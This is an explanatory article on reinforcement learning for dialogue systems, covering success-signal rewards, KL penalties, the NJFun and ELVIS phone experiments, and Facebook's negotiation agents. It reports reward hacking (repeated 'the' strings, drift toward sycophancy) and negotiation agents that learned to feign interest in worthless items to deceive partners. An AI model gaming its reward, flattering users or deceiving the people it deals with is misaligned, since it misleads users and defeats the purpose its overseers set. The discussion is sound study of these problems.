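# Training conversational AI by reinforcement learning from simple success signals

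## How learning from success differs between games and conversations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of action that scored well. Its best-known successes are in board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the results of games against itself. Developers have also applied the method to conversational systems. Around 2000 they used it for telephone information services, and today they use it for chatbots built on large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

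In Go, the success signal is simply a win or a loss. Conversations have rough equivalents, such as whether a caller got the train time or whether a user pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn about talking to people from such signals, and about how much developers must add before the signals are useful.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setup. An agent receives observations and chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything outside the agent, responds. For a chatbot, the environment is mostly the user. The *policy* is the rule or model that decides what the system says next. Mathematically, it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a game or a conversation. A *reward* is a number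 that measures progress towards the goal. A *success signal* is a simple reward with few possible values, often only pass or fail, given at the end of a reply or a whole conversation.

*Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical reward design for a booking system. The last turn earns a reward if the user reached their goal, and every earlier turn subtracts a small constant. If success is worth 20 points and each earlier turn subtracts 1, a successful booking scores 15 when it takes six turns and 10 when it takes eleven, so the reward favors short conversations as well as successful ones.

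Learning from a single score is difficult because the score arrives only after many choices. Suppose a caller hangs up after ten turns. The caller may have hung up because the system misheard a name in the third turn or because it read out a long list in the eighth, but the score is the same either way. *Credit assignment* means working out which earlier choices helped or hurt the outcome. Weisz and colleagues point out that the outcome of a dialogue depends on most of the actions in it, and that the system may never be in the same situation twice, so it cannot simply look at how the same situation turned out before.

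### What a pass or fail mark teaches

Many systems learn by a *policy gradient*. For a language model it works like this. The model receives a prompt x and samples a reply y, which earns a reward r. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network:

change in θ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that reply, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make the reply more probable. The step size is α. The *baseline* b is the expected score, and the difference r − b is the *advantage*. The update makes a reply more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below it. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all replies add up to one and cannot all rise together, but it greatly reduces noise.

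The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the reply's score is applied equally to every token. This is a very crude form of credit assignment, because a good sentence in a failed reply is penalized along with the rest, and only averaging over many replies separates good sentences from bad ones. Weisz and colleagues use a finer method, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the eventual score from each point in the dialogue. Each turn then gets credit according to whether the prediction rose or fell after it. This helps only to the extent that the critic's predictions are accurate, and the critic has to learn them from the same sparse results.

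A baseline that needs no critic takes less compute. The developer samples a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the reply's advantage. If two of eight replies pass, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one reply had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when it is rare.

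If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, so more than nine groups in ten are wasted computation. For a model that succeeds once in a million attempts, only about one group in 125,000 is useful.

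Nobody trains a chatbot from nothing, the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero, because a new network picks tokens more or less at random, and a random string of tokens will almost never answer a question about train times. The model first needs *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of human text, before the success signal can have any effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that leading developers follow this order, pretraining a model and then applying large amounts of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which further trains the model to imitate example replies, often comes in between. At the start of reinforcement learning, the success signal therefore picks out the better replies among those the model already sometimes gives.

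### Why size is not the main difference

The number of possibilities does not fully explain the difference between Go and conversation, because which has more depends on the length of the text. In the paper that introduced AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016) give Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which makes 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible games. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different replies of 20 tokens, so by this count a one-sentence reply is a far smaller problem than Go. At 77 tokens, a short paragraph, there are more possible replies than Go games, and a long conversation has far more possibilities still.

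But neither number is a good measure of how hard the learning is. No program can search either space exhaustively, and a trained policy ignores nearly all of it. Almost every string of 20 tokens is gibberish that a pretrained model would almost never produce. If ten tokens were plausible at each step, 10²⁰ replies would remain. Precup (2022), in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, lists other reasons for the success in Go: a clear and specific task, a great deal of simulated data, and the computing power to use it. In conversation, the task is less clear and specific, and simulated data is scarcer.

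The rules of Go fix which moves are legal and which position follows from each, so a program can work out the consequences of a move without an opponent. A user's reply to a chatbot depends on what the user knows and wants, but the chatbot sees only their words. Older spoken systems could not be sure of the words either. Weisz and colleagues' system keeps a probability distribution over what the user might want. They also added some rules by hand, using a filter that sets the probability of inappropriate actions to zero. For example, the system cannot recommend a restaurant before the caller has asked for anything.

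A Go program can return to move 80 and try something else as often as computing power allows. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that replays exactly. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the same software. Shopping on Amazon is not, because Amazon blocks bots. Conversation is partly grindable. A model can easily write eight replies to one message, but the user reads and answers only one of them and can't be returned to the moment before. If the score depends only on the reply, the developer can easily score all eight. If it depends on what the user does next, the developer can test only one reply in each real conversation, and needs a program that plays the user's part to test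 the others.

When a game of Go ends, the rules determine who won. In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy (2024) asks what the equivalent is for summarising an article, telling a joke, or answering a slightly ambiguous question about a failed software installation. Some conversations have an outcome that can be checked, such as whether a caller got a table for four at eight o'clock. Many don't, and the available signals can mislead. For example, a user may well press thumbs up after receiving medical advice that is confident but wrong.

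AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was always exactly as strong as it was. Self-play also avoids the problem of every attempt in a group failing and leaving nothing to learn from. When two beginners play, one of them wins, so even random play gives informative results from the first game. Two copies of a chatbot have nothing comparable to win. They can be given a scored task, such as a negotiation, but the score doesn't require them to use language that a human would understand.

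### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

In Go, winning is the whole purpose, so a program that wins more often has done what its designers wanted. In conversation, the reward usually stands in for some other purpose. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without serving that purpose.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would judge a reply. According to Karpathy, a chatbot trained long enough against this model may answer many prompts with "the" repeated over and over, because the reward model happens to score such strings highly. Developers can add the strings to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but the chatbot will then find other nonsense that scores well. Karpathy says they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

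The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the trained model's word choices away from those of the model it started from. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With π₀ for the starting model, the training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over replies that the trained model writes. The number β sets the price. Take β = 0.1 and a nonsense string to which the starting model gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰. A policy that answered with that string nearly every time would pay about 0.1 × 46 = 4.6, far more than the single point it could earn for a pass.

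With a pass-or-fail reward, perfectly optimized training would multiply the starting probability of every passing reply by e^(1/β) and then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that began with a 1% success rate would reach about 7% at β = 0.5 and over 99% at β = 0.1. Passing replies would keep their relative probabilities, and a reply that the starting model could never write would stay impossible. A high β therefore makes little use of the success signal, while a low β leaves the model free to exploit any faults in the signal.

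Another limitation of the penalty is that it measures only distance from the starting model, not quality. The penalty is large for repeated "the"s because the starting model hardly ever writes them. It is small for flattery, which is ordinary English of the kind the starting model writes all the time. A chatbot can therefore drift towards *sycophancy*, telling users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests, with little penalty.

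### The argument over simple rewards

Everyone accepts that training on a simple success signal has needed help from additions such as human text and KL penalties. Some expect better methods and richer environments to make this help unnecessary, while others think it supplies most of what a conversational system has to know. Twenty-five years of experiments with conversational systems bear on this disagreement.

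Silver and colleagues (2021), then at DeepMind, make the boldest case for simple rewards. They propose that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This goes beyond an older idea of Richard Sutton, one of the group, that any goal can be written as the maximisation of a summed reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes that idea from the 2021 hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent develops when it pursues one such goal. Silver and colleagues argue that in a rich enough world, almost any goal would produce these abilities. In their example, an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects would have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help in order to do really well. Their small-scale evidence is Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate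 problems, and AlphaZero became good at all of them by maximising wins.

They apply this to language directly. A speaker who can predict and shape the consequences of speech earns more reward. An agent might have to follow directions to food or negotiate for it. No corpus of existing text can contain the best words for dealing with a new disease, so someone has to find them by trying. They also name a user's thumbs up as a possible reward, and see human feedback as a way to express "I'll know it when I see it" goals.

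This position is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but it supports weaker claims about chatbots than the paper's title suggests. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. They also expect a good agent to learn from other signals while pursuing the reward, for instance by predicting what it will observe next. Their argument depends on a rich environment. A chatbot that writes one reply and receives one thumbs-up or thumbs-down has a very limited environment, in which its whole task is to please the reader for a moment.

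*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes human *prejudgement*, in which an expert scores an answer before anyone has acted on it, from *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. A rater who thinks a cake recipe looks good is prejudging it, while a user who baked the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. An assistant that learns from such reports can find good recipes that the expert would have marked down. The distinction matters for thumbs up and thumbs down because the same button can carry either kind of information, depending on when the user presses it.

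To let users set the goal, Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that chooses and combines measured signals into a reward. If a user asked for help learning Spanish, the reward might be their exam results. The network would then be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction, as a manager might change a target after seeing people game it. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. It also loses much of the original simplicity, since the reward is now a learned model that needs its own feedback. An exam result may also arrive after months of lessons, which makes credit assignment far harder than in a ten-turn phone call.

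In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a single number as the reward. They accept that maximising one number can lead agents to develop a language. But they argue that human conversation serves conflicting aims, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust, and that a weighted sum of two aims can miss the desired compromise. Suppose one reply scores 1 for persuasion and 0 for trust, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 on both. With any weights that add up to one, the third reply gets 0.45 and one of the other two gets at least 0.5, so the third never scores highest. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would avoid the problem in this example, but a designer who has only a thumbs up does not have two scores to combine.

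Karpathy's doubt about RLHF concerns the source of the reward. He imagines training AlphaGo this way: people compare pairs of board positions and say which they like better, a reward model learns from perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, and the program learns to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. He expects that this would not have achieved anything interesting, and for the same reason he calls RLHF "just barely RL". He still thinks it useful, because people can pick the best of several poems more easily than they can write one. In 2024 he complained that nobody had shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain. Developers have since trained models at scale on *verifiable rewards*, which a fixed check computes, for instance by comparing an answer with a known one. This answers his complaint for mathematics and code, but much less for jokes. He has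 since grown more sceptical. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports his doubts about the method for training language models, alongside his hopes for interactive environments in which models can test their decisions.

Patel argued in June 2026 that even a perfect check of success would not be enough. It is easy to verify whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet AI has improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding. He blames this on attempts being hard to run and repeat in bulk, and on training methods that need enormous numbers of them. The comparison with coding is only suggestive, because he also mentions that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills a model's memory. His example of a simple signal that works with live users is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits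 to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. Few conversational products get nearly that much feedback on one narrow question.

Patel's sketch of late 2027 still includes a thumbs up or down, which a user gives after working with an AI for a week. After a thumbs up, the model absorbs what it picked up during the week, possibly by training its base version to make the predictions that the experienced version would make. The rating decides only whether the model learns from the week, and what it learns comes from the week itself. If such systems turn out this way, the success signal will have a much smaller role than it has in Go.

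Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. For their first tests of open-ended AI research, they had leading AI agents write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. One would expect such a gap if training on success signals worked well only where success is easy to check. But the gap could have other causes. A research paper is long as well as hard to grade, and most conversations are shorter and less demanding.

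## Telephone information systems trained on task completion

Around 2000, designers of telephone information systems disagreed about how the systems should talk. An open question such as "How may I help you?" lets a caller say everything at once, but the speech recognizers of the time worked better on short, predictable answers. Repeating back each item catches errors but makes the call longer. Designers usually wrote a few complete policies by hand and compared them on real calls, which left thousands of reasonable policies untried. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011) describes a different approach, tried about ten years earlier with a system called NJFun. The system learned when to ask open questions and when to confirm answers, using only the outcomes of calls.

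### Shrinking a phone call to 62 states

NJFun told callers about things to do in New Jersey, such as visiting a winery or a zoo. It asked for an activity, a location and a time of day, in that order and at most twice each. It then searched its database, treating any missing item as "anything will do".

The designers fixed every decision that had an obvious answer. For example, they did not let NJFun say goodbye at the start of a call. They left the system to learn whether to ask for an item with an open question or a more directive one, and whether to confirm an item that the recognizer had picked up.

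NJFun made these decisions from seven facts about the call:

1. whether it had greeted the caller
2. which item it was working on
3. how confident the recognizer was, or whether the caller had confirmed or denied the item
4. whether it had a value for the item
5. how many times it had asked again
6. whether the recognizer was listening for a narrow or a wide range of answers
7. whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

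The list does not include the town, so calls about Lambertville and Morristown could be in the same state. Only 62 combinations of the listed facts could occur. The same states recurred often because NJFun's designers had discarded most of what distinguishes one call from another. NJFun had two options in 42 of the states, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

### Working backwards from the final score

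For training, 54 AT&T employees phoned NJFun to carry out six assigned tasks, completing 311 calls. Whenever NJFun had two options, it picked one at random, so it opened 155 calls with the directive greeting and 156 with the open one. The designers had worded the prompts so that any sequence of choices would make sense to the caller. Every step before the final reward earned 0, and the final reward was +1 if the database search used exactly the activity, location and time in the assigned task, and −1 otherwise.

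From these calls the researchers estimated a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. If NJFun had taken action a in state s 40 times, and the call had moved to state s′ in 30 of them, the estimated probability P(s′ | s, a) was 0.75. The value of each action then follows from the values of the states it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

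Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over all next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ can make later rewards count for less, but Singh and colleagues set it to 1. A computer starts with rough Q values and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

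Because the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end, Q equals 2p − 1, where p is the estimated chance of completing the task if NJFun takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. For example, a Q of 0.2 means a 60% chance.

One task was to find a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. The caller answered the open-ended greeting with "I'd like to find um winetasting in Lambertville in the morning." The recognizer got parts of the sentence wrong but identified the activity, place and time with high confidence. The rest of the call is shown below, where the seven digits give the seven facts in the order listed above.

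| State | Situation | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | Call begins | Open greeting | 0 |
| 1 1 2 1 0 0 0 | Has the activity, high confidence | Move on without confirming | 0 |
| 1 2 2 1 0 0 1 | Has the location, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Ask the caller to confirm Lambertville | 0 |
| 1 3 2 1 0 0 1 | Has the time, high confidence, no earlier trouble | Ask the caller to confirm the morning | 0 |
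| 1 4 0 0 0 0 0 | Has all three items | Search and name a winery | +1 |

Credit for the final +1 passes back to earlier states in the table. Suppose that in the fourth state, NJFun confirmed the time in 20 calls, of which 16 succeeded, and skipped confirmation in another 20, of which 12 succeeded. If no choices remained after that, confirming would have a Q of 0.6 and skipping a Q of 0.2. The equation uses the higher figure, so any action that leads to this state gets credit for 0.6, even in calls where NJFun then skipped confirmation and failed. A good early choice therefore isn't penalized for a bad random choice later. Each call also provides evidence about several choices, so 311 calls could be enough to pick one policy out of 4.4 trillion, even though only 12 calls happened to follow that policy from start to finish.

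The learned policy started with the open question and became more directive when it had to ask again. It mostly confirmed items recognized with lower confidence, but the threshold depended on the item and on what had happened earlier in the call. In the winery call, which followed this policy, NJFun confirmed the location and the time despite high confidence. Singh and colleagues say they would not have predicted the learned pattern for repeated questions.

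### Better completion, unchanged satisfaction

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to a version of NJFun that used the learned policy. They completed 64% of their tasks, compared with 52% in training, a difference just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.059). A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when an item is missing but none is wrong, rose significantly from 1.72 to 2.18 on a scale from −1 to 3 (p = 0.029). The strict reward gives no partial credit. One caller wanted historic sites in Stanhope, but NJFun did not recognize the town and offered a list of 11 sites across the state. The strict reward for that call is −1, the same as for a search in the wrong town.

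The improvement came entirely from callers' later tasks. On the last four tasks, completion rose from 46% to 69% (p < 0.001). On the first two, it fell from 66% to 55%, a change that was not statistically significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suits experienced callers because most of the training calls came from people who had already used the system. This is plausible, but callers were all told to do the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

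Callers also rated each call as good, so-so or bad and filled in a survey. None of the five opinion measures changed significantly. Willingness to use NJFun regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Fewer callers than in training gave very high or very low ratings, and the researchers had no firm explanation for that. The results show no sign of a gain in satisfaction, though a test with 21 people could miss a small one.

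The main comparison was also an easy one for the learned policy, because it was against a policy that chose at random. A competent designer's policy would have been a harder test, but Singh and colleagues did not run one on live callers. Instead, they looked at the training calls that happened to match each of five standard policies. The standard policies' success rates ranged from one in five calls to seven in eleven, compared with ten in twelve for the learned policy. The best standard policy always asked open questions and always confirmed, and the learned policy's lead over it was not statistically significant. This comparison favors the learned policy, since the researchers had chosen it using those same calls. In the live test, the learned policy's success rate fell to 64%, the same as the best standard policy's rate on the training calls. NJFun is good evidence that a system can learn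 from a pass-or-fail score, but with so few calls it is weak evidence that learning beat a sensible design.

### PARADISE: predicting satisfaction from success and cost

Some of the same researchers had already looked for a score that would reflect satisfaction. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed in 1997 that designers could predict it from task success and the costs of the conversation:

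performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The costs cᵢ are measures such as the number of utterances or attempts to repair a misunderstanding. N puts the measures on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its average. The success measure κ corrects for matches that occur by chance. It is κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items exchanged that match the assigned task and P(E) is the share that would match by chance alone. Designers find the weights α and wᵢ by fitting the formula to satisfaction surveys, and can then score new calls without a survey.

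Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for two train timetable systems. The first confirms everything, and it averages 0.83 on κ, the measure of task success, with 27 repair utterances per call. The second averages 0.66, with about 10 repair utterances per call. The fitted weights are 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs, so the second system gets the better score even though it succeeds less often.

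*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011) reports an experiment from around 2000 that used a PARADISE score as the reward for ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone. Callers could finish the tasks whichever options ELVIS chose, so Walker argues that a reward for task completion would have shown no difference between them. In the formula fitted to predict callers' satisfaction, recognition accuracy had a weight of 0.54 and callers' own reports of finishing the task had a weight of 0.27. The formula accounted for 39% of the variation in satisfaction.

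After 219 training calls, average satisfaction with ELVIS rose from 27.5 to 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, even though calls became longer. NJFun showed no such improvement, but the evidence for ELVIS is weak because only six people tested the learned policy, in 18 calls, and the comparison was again with random choices. ELVIS also learned to begin by telling callers what they could say, while NJFun used an open greeting. The two systems had different tasks and rewards, so it is hard to know which led to the different openings.

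A PARADISE score has to be fitted to surveys, and Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that the weights would hold for other systems or tasks. Their success measure also could not distinguish a good answer from a better one, such as a local train from an express. According to the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, people now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

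### When the log and the caller disagree

For ELVIS, Walker relied on callers' reports of success because earlier results had shown that these predicted satisfaction better than a factual check of whether the call had succeeded. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) shows how easily the two can differ, with an example from a phone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge, England. The caller's assigned task was to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The system suggested one and gave its number on request, and the caller said thanks and goodbye. Judged by the log, the call failed because the address never came up, but the caller, who had received everything he asked for, rated it a success.

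*Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, 2018) reports that callers strayed from the assigned task in this way at least 20% of the time. Training on the log alone would penalize the system for what callers forgot. Using only ratings is also a problem because paid callers often answer carelessly.

One solution is to learn only from calls where the caller's judgement of success matches the log. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes a system that first imitated recorded conversations and then trained on 200 such calls. Its success rate rose from 94.5% to 98.2%, although the margins of error were large compared with the gain. Filtering discards many calls, and in the restaurant experiment the researchers needed about 700 to get 500 they could use. It also requires knowing what the caller was supposed to want, which the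 operators of a real service don't know.

Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, removed this requirement with neural networks that judge success from the course of the call alone. They trained the networks on calls with a user simulator, a program that plays a caller whose goal is known. But simulated callers only roughly resemble real ones. For instance, they carry on to the turn limit when a real caller would lose patience and hang up.

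### Asking callers only when their answer would help

The 2016 restaurant system learned to judge success from real callers while learning its policy. It covered about 150 restaurants and chose among 20 actions, such as asking for a price range or naming a restaurant. The reward followed the typical design, with 20 points for success minus the number of turns. The system used two steps to decide whether a call had succeeded.

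First, a neural network condensed each call into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained it on 8,565 recorded calls to compress a call and then reconstruct it, which required no success ratings. Next, a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases and also measures its own uncertainty, estimated the chance of success. For two condensed calls d and d′, it measured similarity as

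k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term is close to p² when the calls are nearly identical and shrinks towards zero as they become less alike, at a rate set by l. The second term is the noise model, which applies only when d and d′ are the same call and allows for wrong ratings. If one caller reports a failure after a call much like 20 others rated as successes, the prediction barely changes.

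For each new call, the method produces a score with mean μ and variance σ² and converts it into a probability of success, Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The system asked the caller for a rating only if this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. For example, if μ is 2 and the system has seen many similar calls, σ² might be 0.5, which gives a probability of 95%, so it would not ask. If the call is unusual and σ² is 8, the probability is 75%, so it would ask, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer trained both the predictor and the policy. When the system didn't ask, the prediction took the place of the answer. The system asked after every call at first and moved to the 0.15 and 0.85 limits over the first 50 calls.

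Su and colleagues compared this system with one that asked callers to rate every call and treated every rating as correct. They trained three policies of each kind. Between the 400th and 500th calls, callers reported success 91.7% of the time with the predictor and 90.7% without it, not a significant difference. Between the 500th and 850th, the figures were 90.9% and 87.1%, a significant difference. The three policies with the predictor used a total of 454 ratings over 2,550 calls, or about 150 each, while the others used 850 each.

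The evidence that the system needed fewer ratings is stronger than the evidence that it succeeded more often. The gain in success appeared only in the later calls, and the researchers measured it with the same unreliable ratings. They think the noise model explains the gain, but they didn't test a version without it. Su's thesis adds a simulation in which callers gave the wrong rating 35% of the time. A system that asked for a rating when it was unsure reached about 93% success, while one that asked after every other call leveled off at a lower rate. Both systems had the noise model, so the difference is evidence for asking when unsure.

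The predictor was much better at recognizing successes than failures. Among the calls where the system did not ask, callers reported 204 failures, and the predictor identified only 52% of them, so the policy was rewarded for success in nearly 100 calls that callers considered failures. Overall the predictor was right 95% of the time, but a rule that always predicted success would have been right 90% of the time. This problem tends to get worse as a system improves, because failures become rarer and the predictor has fewer to learn from.

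### Why success was possible to define

Researchers could define success in the telephone experiments because they assigned each caller a task and therefore knew what the caller was supposed to ask for. The databases were small and neatly organized, so a request consisted of a few values that a program could compare with the task.

The fixed prompts also left little room for reward hacking. NJFun and the restaurant system could only choose when to ask, confirm or inform, so NJFun could not flatter a caller into saying "good", and the restaurant system could not invent an attractive description of a bad restaurant. A language model that chooses its own words has many more ways to earn a good rating without helping, even when developers train it on task completion.

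The restaurant system's predictor worked without access to the assigned tasks, which brings it closer to a real service. But its callers still had such tasks, and asking whether they had found all the information made sense only because they had called for information. Su concedes that task success may be too simple a reward for many commercial systems, but expects it to remain the main component of user satisfaction in most. The AT&T experiments give some reason to doubt this. NJFun's callers completed more tasks without becoming more satisfied, and for ELVIS's callers, being understood correctly counted twice as much toward satisfaction as finishing the task.

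## Negotiation, Diplomacy and persuasion: conversations with a measurable outcome

NJFun and the restaurant system chose among prompts that people had written for them. By 2017 neural networks could write their own sentences, and researchers wanted to know how training on a success signal would affect a program that chose every word. They needed conversations that end with a clear score, and bargaining does, since each side can count what it got.

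### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built a small bargaining game at Facebook. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole set. Some items are worth something to both players, so they can't both get 10. When one player declares a deal, each separately enters the split they think they agreed on, and both score 0 if the entries differ. They can also give up after ten turns, which scores 0.

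Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played 5,808 of these negotiations with each other. They agreed on a deal 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the words of these dialogues, given one player's values, and to predict the final split. This imitation model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

Reinforcement learning came next. Two copies of the imitation model negotiated, and after each negotiation the algorithm updated one of them, the learner. This was a policy gradient with a discount γ added, so that each word the learner had written got a credit of

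γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the learner's score, the baseline μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the position of the word. With γ at 0.95, later words get more credit. If the learner scores 8 when its average is 6, its last word gets a credit of 2, and a word 20 places earlier gets 2 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.72. This weighting is only a rough guess at which words mattered, because an opening demand can decide a negotiation.

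The second copy, the partner, stayed frozen throughout. When Lewis and colleagues updated both copies, the dialogues drifted away from human language. The points depend only on the final split, so two programs that change together can settle on any code that gets them to one. A frozen partner responds sensibly only to the kind of English it learned from people, so the learner has to stay fairly close to that English to get a deal.

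Even with the partner frozen, the learner could still learn odd phrases that happen to make the partner give in. The researchers therefore followed every four reinforcement updates with one supervised update, which trained the learner to predict the human dialogues again. This has the same purpose as a KL penalty but is cruder, because the proportion of supervised updates stays the same however far the model has drifted.

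Lewis and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't change the model's parameters. Before each message, the model writes 10 candidates. For each candidate, it simulates five ways the rest of the conversation could go, writing both sides itself, and calculates the points at the end of each. It then sends the candidate with the highest average. Go programs look ahead in a similar way, but here the simulated partner's replies are only guesses at what a person would say.

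### Higher scores and fewer deals

The researchers tested each system against the imitation model and against people, who believed they were negotiating with other people. The first number in each pair is the system's average score and the second is its partner's.

| System | Against the imitation model | Against people, all talks | Against people, agreed deals only | Share of talks with people ending in a deal |
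|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Simulated continuations | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

In negotiations with humans, the model that Lewis and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning averaged 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 for their imitation model. It reached agreement less often, in 67.3% of talks compared with 76.5%, and a failed talk scores 0. Lewis and colleagues say that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation, but this is true only when failed talks are left out, which gives averages of 6.4 and 6.2. The average over all talks is the fairer test, because leaving out failures raises the score of a stubborn negotiator who turns poor deals into no deals.

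Averaged over all negotiations, only the system that simulated continuations without reinforcement learning scored higher than the imitation model. Adding reinforcement learning to that system lowered its average from 5.2 to 4.6. The combined system outscored the people it negotiated with, but mainly because they scored so poorly. Its average was 0.1 points lower than the imitation model's, while its partners averaged 1.6 points less than the imitation model's partners.

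The trouble came from training against a frozen partner, the imitation model. The trained models often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The imitation model tended to give in, while people walked away, even though walking away earned them nothing. Over 90% of the combined system's talks with the imitation model ended in a deal, so training gave it little reason to avoid stubbornness. It also learned to open messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which frustrated human partners. In the human dialogues those words usually come at the end, so a simulated partner rarely kept arguing after them.

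The models also learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball, the hats were worth 5 points each to the combined system and everything else was worth 0. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books and asked for just the hats. The person accepted and got 6 points, and the system got 10.

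Lewis and colleagues call this deception, which the agents learned "simply by trying to achieve their goals". They report numerous cases but not how often it happened. Asking for too much and then settling for less is also an ordinary way to bargain, and a program could learn, without estimating what its partner believes, that this raises its score. Either way, the partner came away with a false impression, and the scoring did not penalize the system for creating it.

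### Rewarding the choice of what to say

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, blame the drift away from English on treating every word as a separate action. They split the model into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the conversation and picks a code of ten symbols, each with 20 possible values, which allows about ten trillion codes. The decoder turns the code into a sentence. Both first learn from human dialogues, without labels for what any code should mean. Reinforcement learning then changes only the encoder.

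Because the decoder stays fixed, the reward can change which code the system chooses but not how the decoder puts that code into words. The codes, which the researchers call *latent actions*, also make credit assignment easier. For ten messages of ten words each, the algorithm divides the credit among 10 choices of code instead of 100 choices of word.

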